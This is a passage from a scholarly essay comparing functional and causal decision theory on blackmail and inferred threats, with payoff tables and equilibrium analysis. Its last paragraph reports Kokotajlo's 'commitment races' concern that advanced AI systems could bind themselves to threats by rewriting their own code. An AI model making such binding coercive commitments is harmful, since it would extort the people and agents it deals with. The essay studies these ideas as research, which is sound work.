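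Soares thinks all deterministic decision-making involves reasoning of this kind. A program that compares several options will choose only one, so every other option is, strictly speaking, impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same point to answer the charge that FDT agents are deluded about causation. An FDT agent imagines its function having an output it can't have, but a deterministic CDT agent also imagines its body doing something it can't do. In their view, the theories differ in which impossibilities the agent imagines, and the ones FDT uses lead to better results.

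The defenders admit that none of this would convince a consistent CDT agent. Soares says in the MIRI exchange that CDT agents should commit to acting like FDT agents in problems that begin in the future, and that he has done so himself. But he grants that no argument could persuade a true CDT agent to do the same in problems that began in its past. Retro blackmail can count against CDT only for someone who hasn't settled on a theory and finds it absurd to pay the researcher. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may choose inconsistently over time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they would rather reserve "rational" for a procedure that recommends its own use, and that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want.

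### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit this claim to fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. The limit excludes a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It also excludes a predictor who rewards agents for following an invented "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Such cases don't help decide between theories, because the agent can't earn the reward by choosing well in the problem it faces.

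The blackmailer is fair in the same way as Newcomb's predictor, since she responds only to whether the agent would pay. But this holds only if "behaviour in that problem" includes what the agent would do with a letter it never receives. A critic who thinks only an agent's response to its actual observations should matter can reject the blackmail cases as unfair, for the same reason they can reject the coin case.

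A precise definition of a fair problem has been hard to find. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who does what the copy does. An FDT agent always loses this game, while a CDT agent may win. The game seems to meet the informal definition because the punishment depends only on the act, yet it is clearly unfair to FDT. The natural remedy is to have each agent play against a copy of itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general rule for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

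Later work has come closer for some kinds of problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) defines a class of problems in which the agent chooses a policy and a fixed function of that policy determines what each of the other players does. A player whose function returns the agent's policy is in effect a copy of the agent. In this framework, every agent in the game above is trying to act differently from its own copy, and no agent can win without randomising. The blackmailer also fits the framework, since she threatens an agent only if its policy is to pay.

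Comparing decision theories requires a measure of performance as well as a definition of fairness. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining such a measure. His own measure is how a population would fare if everyone in it had to follow the theory. He assumes the theory has no direct causal effect on an agent's utility, a condition close to fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of the objection, saying they would like a general measure for comparing theories but don't know what it would formally mean for a theory to be optimal.

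The fairness standard also supports the defenders' case less than it may seem to, because the distant agent that punishes every refusal it predicts meets it too. Against that agent, an FDT agent does better than a CDT agent only by giving in. FDT agents could therefore do best in fair problems and still give in to extortion in some of them.

### From delivered threats to inferred ones

Whether refusal protects the agent depends on what the threatener wants. The researcher and the blackmailer both lose heavily if they make a threat and the target refuses, so they won't make one if they accurately predict refusal. Refusal doesn't protect the agent from a threatener that would make the threat anyway, however well it predicts.

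If the distant agent were as careful as the blackmailer, it would leave predicted refusers alone, and an FDT agent could refuse it safely. A mistaken prediction might not do any harm either. The blackmailer's mistakes cause harm because her program runs until the money arrives. But the distant agent never observes whether the target pays, so if it wrongly predicts payment, it believes the target has complied and has no reason to punish it. It could punish that target only if it later made a more accurate prediction or learned of the refusal in some other way.

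But a distant agent that acts on a single prediction and threatens only those it expects to pay never punishes anybody. It leaves alone the targets it expects to refuse, and it has no reason to punish the rest because it expects them to pay. A target that understands this has nothing to gain by paying. To give such a target a reason to pay, the agent has to be willing to punish at least some of the refusals it predicts, so refusing no longer guarantees that a target will be left alone.

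## The causal decision theorist's case

A causal decision theorist holds that an agent should weigh only what its act can change, so it can ignore how a distant agent would treat a refusal. It should pay a kidnapper who asks for little enough, and keep its money when no signal can reach the threatener. Such an agent needs no theory of which predictions depend on its choices, and it never sacrifices anything for a world it knows to be unreal.

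### Disregard as a refusal

A threatener that predicts a CDT agent will ignore inferred threats has as much reason to leave it alone as if the agent had sworn never to pay, even though the agent isn't trying to deter anyone. If the distant agent again gains $1,000 from each target that pays and spends $4,000 on each punishment, a thousand such CDT agents would bring it nothing, and punishing them all would cost it $4 million.

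This refusal is firmer than an FDT agent's in one respect, because neither greater damage nor better prediction makes a CDT agent give in. An FDT agent gives in once the threatened damage is large enough to make up for the threat's improbability, so a distant agent can hope to succeed by threatening something worse.

CDT protects an agent only from a threatener that wants compliance and can tell which targets it can influence. A threatener that punishes regardless of how its targets respond will punish CDT agents too. A threatener that mostly faces FDT agents might also punish CDT agents, if exempting anyone who refuses would tempt the FDT agents to refuse.

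### Threats that arrive

When the agent's response does affect the damage, the same reasoning leads it to pay. Schwarz calls this standard lore among decision theorists in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, Stormy knows of an indiscretion of Donald's. If she blackmails him and he exposes her, both of them suffer, so a rational Donald pays. Stormy can foresee this, so she blackmails him. Donald would do better if she believed him irrational. Every CDT agent is in Donald's position when it faces a blackmailer who can predict it, and in retro blackmail it will even spend money to remain an agent that pays.

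Defenders of FDT find it odd that CDT agents would pay to lose options. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, for example, describes a hypothetical offer, made before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, to force a CDT agent to take one box. The agent would pay $500,000 for this, even though it could take one box for free.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz argues that an agent that binds itself turns its future self into an automaton, which carries out a plan without deciding anything. A rational agent may therefore end up taking one box, or refusing a blackmailer, although no agent could rationally decide to do so at the time. Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents must be able to bind themselves in this way.

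He is more doubtful about binding oneself in advance against every predictor one might meet. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only for people who would take two boxes in the original problem. Everyone who faces the demon takes both boxes, but those disposed to one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, while those disposed to two-box leave with $1,001,000. A similar demon could punish people disposed to refuse blackmail. Without knowing which demons are more common, an agent can't tell whether a general policy of refusal would benefit it.

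A reader replied that people reward each other for trustworthiness all the time, while vengeful demons are rare. This is plausible among humans, but nobody has comparable evidence about distant agents.

### One dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz's most direct objection to FDT uses a case in which a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about something the victim has done that would ruin them if it became public. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people respond but not infallible, so he might blackmail even an FDT agent. The victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again, so refusing can't build a useful reputation.

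Schwarz thinks it would be insane for the victim of a threat not to pay. An FDT agent refuses because agents with that policy rarely receive such threats. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because the threat has already arrived and the victim can no longer choose to avoid it.

A reader correctly objected that an FDT agent would pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand were small enough. If ruin costs $100,000 and the blackmailer demands $1, an FDT agent pays when the blackmailer mistakenly threatens more than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz answered that his objection only requires a more accurate blackmailer. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in a million, a policy of refusing costs ten cents on average and a policy of paying costs $1. Refusing then saves FDT agents an average of ninety cents each, but one in a million of them refuses to pay $1 and is ruined.

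Schwarz admits that he can't prove his verdict from premises both sides accept. He also questions the defenders' main evidence, that FDT agents do better, because the result depends on how one measures success. In mechanical blackmail with an error rate of 0.09%, FDT agents do slightly better than CDT agents on average, but among agents holding the letter, FDT agents do far worse. The second comparison takes the problem as given, while the average also counts how often each kind of agent faces it, which would matter to an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime.

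Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better by the engineer's measure. Results like those of *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, in which FDT agents compete directly with followers of other theories, therefore don't settle his dispute with FDT's defenders. He would rather ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. By that standard, CDT agents also do better against inferred threats. An agent that refuses is $1,000 richer than one that pays, whether or not the distant agent has already destroyed the $1,000,000.

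Schwarz also thinks FDT agents can do worse over a lifetime. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none and the man would not exist. He prefers a miserable existence to none, so if he follows FDT he has children. A CDT agent in his position doesn't, and is happier.

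The case resembles an inferred threat without a threatener, because the man accepts misery to avoid a loss that a past decision has already ruled out. One reader thought the comparison unfair, since the FDT agent's alternative to misery is not existing, while the CDT agent's alternative is a good life. Another argued that the father can't have faced the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice.

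### Pride as a substitute

Schwarz suggests that we could also build an agent that refuses blackmail by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. If Donald would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than submit, his preferences lead him to refuse. Stormy can predict this as easily as she could predict an FDT agent's refusal.

Pride works against a delivered threat if it is strong enough. Let s be the value the agent places on not submitting. A proud CDT agent refuses when

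c + s > e × D

With a price of $1,000, damage of $1,000,000 and certain execution, s must be above $999,000. A blackmailer who can threaten enough damage can overcome any fixed amount of pride. To be secure, an agent would need pride that grows with the threat, or would have to care about hurting the blackmailer as much as the blackmailer could hurt it.

Inferred threats don't test pride in the same way, because a CDT agent refuses them even without it. Pride gives the agent a second reason to keep the $1,000, but has no effect on a threatener that punishes every refusal. The table compares how much money three kinds of agent lose on average, assuming the proud agent is proud enough to refuse every threat.

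| Threatener | Plain CDT agent | Proud CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer who perfectly predicts responses and threatens only payers | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Blackmailer who threatens everyone and always carries out the threat | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Distant agent, 99% accurate, that punishes every predicted refusal | $990,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The second row shows the cost of refusing a blackmailer who would have threatened the agent regardless, which a proud agent does and an FDT agent does not. At these stakes, pride saves money only if fewer than one in a thousand of the blackmailers who would threaten a payer would also threaten a proud agent. The agent must also be proud before the blackmailer makes a prediction, and the blackmailer must be able to detect that pride.

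Schwarz says he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. This concern would lead the agent to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, but it would also give a kidnapper more to threaten. A distant agent couldn't exploit the concern unless the CDT agent stopped reasoning causally.

One of Schwarz's readers objected that the whole approach blurs the line between goals and strategies. If a designer can repair any bad choice by changing what the agent wants, no result can count against a decision theory. Schwarz's proud agent is still a counterexample to the claim that only FDT agents resist blackmail, and humans may have evolved to be like it.

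### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) contains the best-known case against FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She wrote a note explaining that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

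An FDT agent takes Left because it compares the policies as they stand before the prediction. A policy of taking Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, and a policy of taking Right almost certainly costs $100. Left is the better policy unless the agent would pay more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid burning to death.

MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring should take the act with the highest payoff. CDT and EDT agents both take Right.

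MacAskill doesn't specify whether the predictor simulated the agent looking at the bomb, and the case poses a difficulty only if it did. A commenter pointed out that if the simulated agent saw no bomb, it would have taken Left. An agent that does see a bomb would then know the predictor had made a mistake, and a UDT agent would take Right.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) starts its defense of FDT from the claim that the agent and the predictor are dependent because both rely on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill could accept that dependence and still deny that it gives an agent who sees a bomb in a box any reason to take that box.

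Demski gave a different reply in the comments on MacAskill's critique. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that the fair test is how well they do across that whole process. MacAskill finds this no more convincing than choosing an avocado sandwich because you used to expect to like it, after tasting both avocado and hummus and preferring hummus. Demski answered that the best policy, judged by the prior, is to eat whichever one turns out to taste better. He is right about sandwiches, but his answer doesn't help with Bomb, where, unlike in the sandwich case, the outcome depends on what the agent would have done after observing something different.

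Guaranteed Payoffs supports only part of the causal theorist's position on threats. An agent that follows the principle pays the $1 blackmailer if the blackmailer is certain to carry out his threat, and keeps its $1,000 when the predictor's coin has landed tails. But the principle doesn't apply when a target is unsure whether a distant agent has destroyed its $1,000,000, so an EDT agent can follow it and still pay that extortionist. To justify ignoring the inferred threat, the causal theorist must also claim that an agent should ignore what its act reveals about things it can't affect when choosing what to do.

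### When two processes run the same algorithm

MacAskill also argues that FDT agents often can't know what their theory recommends. Most predictors don't simulate anyone. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, a predictor can beat chance by knowing where someone comes from. An FDT agent would probably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, although most people who favour one-boxing don't care how the predictor works.

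An FDT agent could ignore a distant extortionist that predicted its response from its nationality or a gene. But it would also lose its reason to refuse a blackmailer who predicted its response that way, because its policy would no longer affect whether the letter came. FDT agents' exposure to inferred threats and their resistance to delivered ones both require that the prediction depend on the agent's policy, and it isn't clear when it does.

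MacAskill imagines a physical process that influences both people's choices and the contents of the box. An FDT agent ignores this correlation and takes both boxes. Now suppose somebody inspects the process, predicts each person's choice from it and fills the box accordingly. An FDT agent then presumably takes one box. We can imagine a range of cases in between, with predictors who understand less and less of what they are doing, and somewhere in that range a tiny change reverses the FDT agent's choice. MacAskill finds such a jump implausible.

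More fundamentally, MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same sums in a different notation if its makers use the sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks that only the choice of interpretation decides which of these it does. On that view, there may be no fact about whether a distant agent's model runs the target's algorithm, and so none about whether an FDT agent should give in to the extortion.

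Some philosophers of mind believe this problem has a solution. A commenter on a later critique cites David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation, and says the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. Even if that is correct, a distant agent's model of an FDT agent will usually be a different and cruder algorithm, and the FDT agent must still work out how the model's output would change if its own output did.

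### The exchange of 2026

The argument revived in June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a long attack on FDT by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). Bentham's Bulldog claims that FDT gives agents no guidance even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. Filling this gap with ordinary probabilities, by asking what the agent would expect on learning its algorithm's output, turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT, whose followers would refuse to smoke in the lesion case.

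The post adds a case in which the FDT agent does benefit from its policy. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those who, according to a 99.9% accurate simulation, would painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no further benefit. An FDT agent wakes up, lives for thirty years and then cuts off its leg. Like Parfit's hitchhiker paying in the city, it gives something up for a benefit it has already received. The agent in Bomb has received nothing, because its policy failed to keep the bomb out of the box. Someone could accept paying in the city and still reject the other two acts, but they would have to explain why the size of the sacrifice matters.

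According to Bentham's Bulldog, decision theory concerns which acts are rational, and the design of agents is a separate subject. On this view, it may be useful to be an agent that refuses extortion, but once a demand arrives, the rational act is to comply. A reader on LessWrong called this an attempt to win by definition. The complaint is partly fair, though Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar one about FDT's defenders. When they say that FDT agents get the most utility, they count only utility that depends on the agent's algorithm. A causal theorist can just as easily count only the utility that the agent's acts cause.

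Four days later, a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT replied by recasting Bomb as a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 for its return. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but the extortionist has also wasted a hack and risked police attention. He therefore predicts the company's response first and attacks only if he expects payment. Encrypting the data corresponds to placing the bomb, and the ransom demand to the predictor's note.

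Extortionists attack a company known to pay, but they attack one known to refuse only when they misjudge it, which happens in one case in a trillion trillion. The company then refuses and suffers the loss. According to the reply, accepting this loss is part of a winning policy, just as players in many games accept a loss in one branch to do better in the others. The reply also expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle whether one should judge the branch or the policy.

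The comparison makes the FDT agent's choice easier to understand, partly because it changes the case. MacAskill's predictor has no stated aim and loses nothing by placing a bomb, while an extortionist loses something by attacking a victim who refuses. A company also usually keeps trading after an attack, so even a CDT agent running it might refuse to pay in order to discourage other criminals. MacAskill excluded such reasons by making his agent the last person in the universe. A company with no other criminals to discourage, and with its data already encrypted, would still face Schwarz's question of why it shouldn't pay.

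### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Philosophers were arguing about this well before FDT. David Gauthier proposed constrained maximisation, a theory on which a person keeps mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and otherwise maximises their own utility. People who accept the theory often do better, because others will make agreements with them. Stephen Darwall explains that Gauthier concluded from this both that people should accept the theory and that it is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that what FDT agents do is rational because those agents succeed.

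In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Derek Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other a slave. The other can stay free only by becoming a "threat-ignorer", someone disposed to ignore threats whatever the consequences. Parfit agrees that acquiring this disposition could be the best thing to do, but he denies that this makes it rational to ignore a threat that comes anyway if doing so would be fatal. He had argued in 1984 that people might be unable to become threat-ignorers without changing their beliefs about what is rational, but the new beliefs could be useful without being true.

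*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, uses Parfit's example against the forum's own decision theories. It argues that a two-boxer who envies a one-boxer's wealth doesn't envy the choice to take one box. She wishes she could have had the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor examined her and then taken both boxes. Nobody can rely on doing this against an accurate predictor, but the wish is coherent, and it shows the difference between what the predictor rewards and what the agent gains by choosing.

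MacAskill builds this separation into a theory he calls Global CDT, which evaluates acts, dispositions and rules separately by their causal consequences. Paying a blackmailer can then be the right act even when refusing is the right disposition to have. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) offers defenders of FDT a similar compromise. They could concede that refusing is irrational at the time but recommend that everyone commit in advance to whatever they would have wanted to commit to.

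According to that essay, Global CDT still gives the wrong answer in counterfactual mugging when the agent learns of the offer only after the coin has landed. By then, no disposition the agent adopts can earn it the reward for heads. But the same feature protects the agent in the hostile version of the problem. If it learns of the predictor's threat and sees tails at the same moment, it has no reason to become someone who pays.

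Gauthier eventually took a position between these. As *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* describes his view, an agent should abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave the agent worse off than never having made it. Parfit's hitchhiker should pay, because without the commitment he would have died in the desert. The agent that sees tails should keep its money. But suppose an agent has committed to refusing blackmail and receives a letter demanding $1,000 and threatening $1,000,000 in damage. Keeping the commitment would leave it worse off than if it had never committed and had simply paid. By Gauthier's test it should pay, and a blackmailer who can work this out will send the letter.

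## Whether threateners adapt to their targets

A blackmailer adapts to his target if he makes the threat only when he predicts that the target will pay. Defenders of UDT and FDT usually have this responsive kind of threatener in mind when they argue that a policy of refusing deters threats. Critics usually have in mind an unconditional threatener, like the distant agent that punishes every refusal it predicts. Much of the dispute about extortion is about how common each kind is, and whether the target's policy affects that.

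### A game with two equilibria

Suppose a threatener can either make a threat or do nothing. A target that faces a threat can pay or refuse, and refusing sets off the damage automatically. In each cell below, the target's payoff comes first and the threatener's second:

| | Threatener threatens | Threatener does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Target's policy is to pay | −10, +10 | 0, 0 |
| Target's policy is to refuse | −100, −5 | 0, 0 |

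The price is 10, the damage is 100, and a failed threat costs the threatener 5.

An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. This game has two, leaving aside policies that involve chance. In one, the threatener threatens and the target pays. The target would lose another 90 by refusing, and the threatener would give up 10 by doing nothing. In the other, the target would refuse and the threatener does nothing. The threatener would lose 5 by threatening, and the target would gain nothing by switching to a policy of paying, since there is no threat either way.

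Many game theorists would discard the refusal equilibrium because it depends on the target refusing after a threat is made, when it would have no reason to refuse. A CDT agent sees no reason to refuse at that point, so it gives in. An agent that chooses a policy and keeps to it can reach the refusal equilibrium, but only if the threatener works out that policy before deciding whether to make the threat.

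The outcome therefore depends on who settles its policy first, in logical rather than chronological order. If the target goes first, it picks refusal, the threatener leaves it alone, and the target gets 0. If the threatener goes first, it picks threatening, the target's best reply is to pay, and the threatener gets 10. If each acts as though it were first, the threatener threatens anyway and the target refuses, so the target gets −100 and the threatener gets −5, the worst result for both.

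More sophisticated policies don't remove the problem. The threatener could be responsive or unconditional. The target could refuse everyone, or it could pay only unconditional threateners, since those are the only ones its refusal can't deter. If each side can see which sort the other is, the payoffs are these:

| | Threatener is unconditional | Threatener is responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays only unconditional threateners | −10, +10 | 0, 0 |
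| Target refuses everyone | −100, −5 | 0, 0 |

If a target gives in only to threateners it can't deter, every threatener has a reason to become impossible to deter. Refusing everyone removes that reason, provided the threatener takes the target's policy into account.

### What FDT leaves open

A target that follows FDT should refuse if the threatener chose its policy by modelling the target, because the threatener's policy then depends on the target's. The target should give in if the threatener decided to threaten without considering the target, because the threatener's policy would then be the same even if the target refused. FDT doesn't determine which case the target is in.

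When the threatener also follows FDT, it faces the same uncertainty about the target. Each can model the other's policy as depending on its own decision function and conclude that the other will give in. The reasoning that leads twins to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't resolve this, because it relies on both twins computing the same function on the same input. A threatener and its target have different inputs and options, so neither can assume that the other's output will match its own.

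DiGiovanni (2023) makes a more general version of this objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He is replying to people who think agents can avoid conflict by rejecting demands in proportion to their unfairness, as Yudkowsky proposed for the ultimatum game. He argues that this works if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy, or if the other side chooses its policy as a best response, but he sees no good reason to be confident of either. An agent that commits to fairness deliberately keeps its policy independent of the other agent's so that nobody can exploit it, and the other agent may do the same.

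In the comments, a reader suggested that an agent might moderate its demands after reading the other agent's source code and seeing that a high demand would fail. DiGiovanni replied that the agent making the high demand could equally expect the other to read its commitment and adjust. The same problem arises in extortion when a target expects its refusal to deter threats, because the threatener can use the same reasoning to expect that its commitment to threaten will make the target pay.

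Two agents that follow the same decision theory may still reason differently, because they may model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. DiGiovanni adds that no bargaining method is best against every opponent, so agents with different histories may learn methods suited to different opponents. For example, a threatener that has mostly met targets that give in and a target that has mostly met threateners that adapt to their targets could each have learnt a method that works against the opponents it has met.

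He also distinguishes bargaining problems from collective action problems, in which all sides prefer the same outcome and only have to coordinate on it. A prisoner's dilemma is usually a collective action problem. Even CDT agents can cooperate in one if they can read each other's programs and commit to cooperating only with programs that do the same. The threat game is a bargaining problem because the target prefers no threat, the threatener prefers payment, and no other outcome is better for both than either of these. Better ways of making commitments won't determine which of these two outcomes they get.

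Updatelessness doesn't settle it either. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents with different priors can still clash, as in Chicken. Suppose a target believes that 5% of threateners are unconditional and the rest would leave a refuser alone. In the game above, it expects to lose 5 from a policy of refusing and 10 from a policy of paying, so it refuses. Suppose also that a threatener can't tell targets apart and believes that half of them pay. It expects to gain 2.5 by threatening, so it threatens. Both beliefs might be reasonable given each side's evidence, yet when these two meet, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 5.

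The target's position is weaker than a driver's in Chicken. A driver gains by going straight whenever the other has already decided to swerve, but a target gains nothing by refusing if the threatener has already decided whether to threaten. Refusing helps the target only when the threatener's decision depends on the target's policy.

### The condition for refusal

Refusal would be a mistake if the share of threateners that are unconditional, u, were large enough. Suppose that all threateners predict accurately and that the target can't tell which ones are unconditional.

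Take delivered threats first. Every threatener threatens a target whose policy is to pay, so that policy costs c each time the target encounters one. Only unconditional threateners threaten a target whose policy is to refuse. They make up a share u of those it encounters and cause damage D with probability e. Refusing is the better policy when

u × e × D < c

The chance of a mistaken threat in the FDT paper's blackmail case corresponds to u here, because both measure how often a refuser is threatened anyway. If responsive threateners mistakenly threaten refusers at a rate m, the formula needs u + (1 − u) × m in place of u.

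If the price is $1,000, the damage is $1,000,000 and threateners always carry out refused threats, the threshold for u is 0.1%. Refusing costs the target an average of $500 if one threatener in 2,000 is unconditional and $10,000 if one in 100 is, while paying costs $1,000.

For delivered threats, the probability that a threatener exists doesn't affect whether paying or refusing is the better policy. A target who would pay loses nothing if no kidnapper turns up, so a small chance of meeting one reduces the expected loss from both policies by the same proportion.

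With an inferred threat, the target has to spend the $1,000 whether or not anybody is out there, but refusing costs it something only if somebody is. Let r again be the probability that a threatener with this demand exists. The target should refuse when

r × u × e × D < c

Suppose the damage is $1 billion and the chance that the threatener exists is one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives $1,000,000, so at a price of $1,000 the threshold for u is again 0.1%:

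| | Delivered threat | Inferred threat |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damage | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000,000 |
| Chance that the threatener exists | Makes no difference | 0.1% |
| Cost of refusing if u is 0.05% | $500 | $500 |
| Cost of refusing if u is 1% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Refuse if u is below | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If unconditional threateners managed to carry out only one threat in ten, both thresholds would rise to 1%. In the small game at the start, where the damage is only ten times the price, the threshold is 10%.

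A target that refuses threats can also learn more from a threat it receives than from one it infers. If threateners predict accurately, receiving a threat tells the target that this threatener is unconditional, meaning it makes threats even to those who will refuse. An updateless agent still refuses, as it does when a fallible blackmailer threatens it by mistake. A target that only infers a threat gets no such evidence, so it can only estimate the share of unconditional threateners.

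It is hard to be confident that the share of unconditional threateners is below such a low threshold. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm. He thinks they are riskier than fair ones, because a narrower range of agents will accept them, and that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric kinds of fairness. But he also thinks the range of possible minds is too large to rule aggressive demands out. If he is right, unconditional threateners are uncommon, which would justify refusal in the small game but not at a threshold of 0.1%, where one unconditional threatener among several hundred responsive ones is too many.

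### Why the share isn't fixed

The formula treats u as fixed and known to the target. But threateners can choose which sort to be, and their choice may depend on what targets do.

Suppose all targets refuse when u is below the threshold and pay when it is above. In the small game, when u is below the threshold, a responsive threatener breaks even and an unconditional one loses 5 on each target, so threateners have a reason to stop being unconditional and u tends to fall. When u is above the threshold, every threatener collects 10 from each target. An unconditional threatener then does no worse than a responsive one, because no threat fails, but threateners as a group profit only because enough of them are unconditional to keep targets paying. By following the formula, targets reward threateners for pushing u past the threshold and keeping it there.

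An individual threatener may still prefer to leave unconditional threats to others. If targets can't tell unconditional threateners from responsive ones, an unconditional threatener bears all the losses from its failed threats, while any payments those threats encourage go to all threateners. A responsive threatener gets the same payments without the losses. The incentive to become unconditional is much stronger if targets can tell the difference and pay only unconditional threateners, as in the second table. A threatener then earns 10 by being unconditional and nothing by being responsive.

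Making an exception for threateners that can't be deterred is a particular problem when threats are inferred, because it rewards exactly those that became undeterrable in order to make the target give in. A kidnapper's victim may know nothing about the kidnapper beyond the contents of the ransom note. But the target of an inferred threat has to model the threatener to learn of the threat, and a model good enough for that may well show whether the threatener would have threatened a target that refuses.

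A target that counts the effects of its policy should therefore use the value u would have if it refused. Suppose 2% of threateners are unconditional, but only one in forty of these would have been unconditional if it had predicted that targets like this one would refuse. If the target in the $1,000,000 case uses the 2% figure, it expects to lose $20,000 by refusing, so it pays. But if its policy were to refuse, u would be only 0.05% and its expected loss would be $500, which makes refusing the better policy.

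The one in forty are threateners that the target's policy doesn't affect. Some might enjoy causing damage. Somebody might have built others to carry out threats without considering who would give in. Others may have committed to their threats before modelling any target. In the example, refusing remains the better policy as long as such threateners make up less than 0.1% of all threateners, no matter how many of the rest make unconditional threats for profit.

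A threatener may also threaten everyone because it can't predict who will pay. A criminal who spreads ransomware may know little about how any one victim will respond. With the payoffs of the small game, threatening everyone is profitable if more than a third of targets pay. One target's refusal won't protect it from such a criminal, but if enough targets refuse, his threats will stop being profitable.

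Refusing the criminal is a collective action problem among targets, and FDT agents may have an advantage in it. A CDT target that has been attacked pays 10 instead of losing 100. If 70% of targets are FDT agents that reason so similarly that they all make the same choice, each can take into account the effect of all of them refusing. At most 30% of targets would then pay, and the criminal would lose at least 0.5 per attack on average, so he would have no reason to continue. If only half of the targets were linked in this way and the rest paid, he would still make 2.5 per attack on average, so the FDT agents' refusals wouldn't stop him and each of them would lose 100.

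Refusers and unconditional threateners can thus each do well when the other side is mostly willing to adapt, but each keeps losing when surrounded by the other. With these payoffs, a refuser loses twenty times as much as an unconditional threatener in each clash, so targets take a risk if they try to outlast threateners.

### Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

The best argument for a low u is that carrying out a failed threat leaves the threatener worse off. The small game omits the choice of whether to carry it out by making the damage automatic. If it could choose after a refusal, a CDT threatener with no reputation to protect would not carry out the threat, and a target that knew this would refuse.

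Gauthier's test in *Assure and Threaten* separates promises from threats. Under the test, an agent should abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave the agent worse off than never having made it. Parfit's hitchhiker should keep his promise to pay, because he is still better off than if he had never made it. A threatener that carries out a failed threat ends up with −5, but it would have had 0 if it had never made the threat. It should therefore drop the threat, and anyone who knows that it follows the test can ignore its threats.

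Under Gauthier's test, a blackmail victim should pay if the alternative is to suffer the damage. But a blackmailer who also follows the test won't carry out his threat, so the victim has no damage to avoid by paying. Among people who all accept the test, one-off threats would fail if carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off. Someone who accepts the test is still exposed to a threatener that doesn't.

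Defenders of UDT can't easily use this argument. An updateless threatener judges the policy "threaten, and punish refusal" from its prior. If it expects more than a third of targets to give in, the policy is profitable, so it punishes those who refuse, even though each punishment loses it 5 and gains it nothing. It can justify this by saying that the policy looked best beforehand, just as an updateless target can when it refuses a blackmailer. Anyone who accepts this justification from the target needs a further reason to reject it from the threatener.

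The threatener and the target have different things to lose, so the strength of the argument depends on how much the threatener loses by punishing. If the threatener loses 1 instead of 5 when a threat fails, threatening everyone is profitable once more than about one target in eleven gives in. The fact that the threatener started the conflict is a weaker reason to distinguish the two sides, because neither theory gives that moral difference any weight unless the agent cares about it.

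*The Commitment Races problem* considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, so we might expect the same of advanced AI systems. Kokotajlo replies that such systems could bind themselves far more easily, by altering their own code, and that others might find it harder to retaliate against them. They might also care less about their reputations. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she couldn't make herself carry it out. Kokotajlo asks the reader to imagine a toddler who could. That ability would raise e and make it easier to be an unconditional threatener, though it wouldn't by itself make anyone want to be one.

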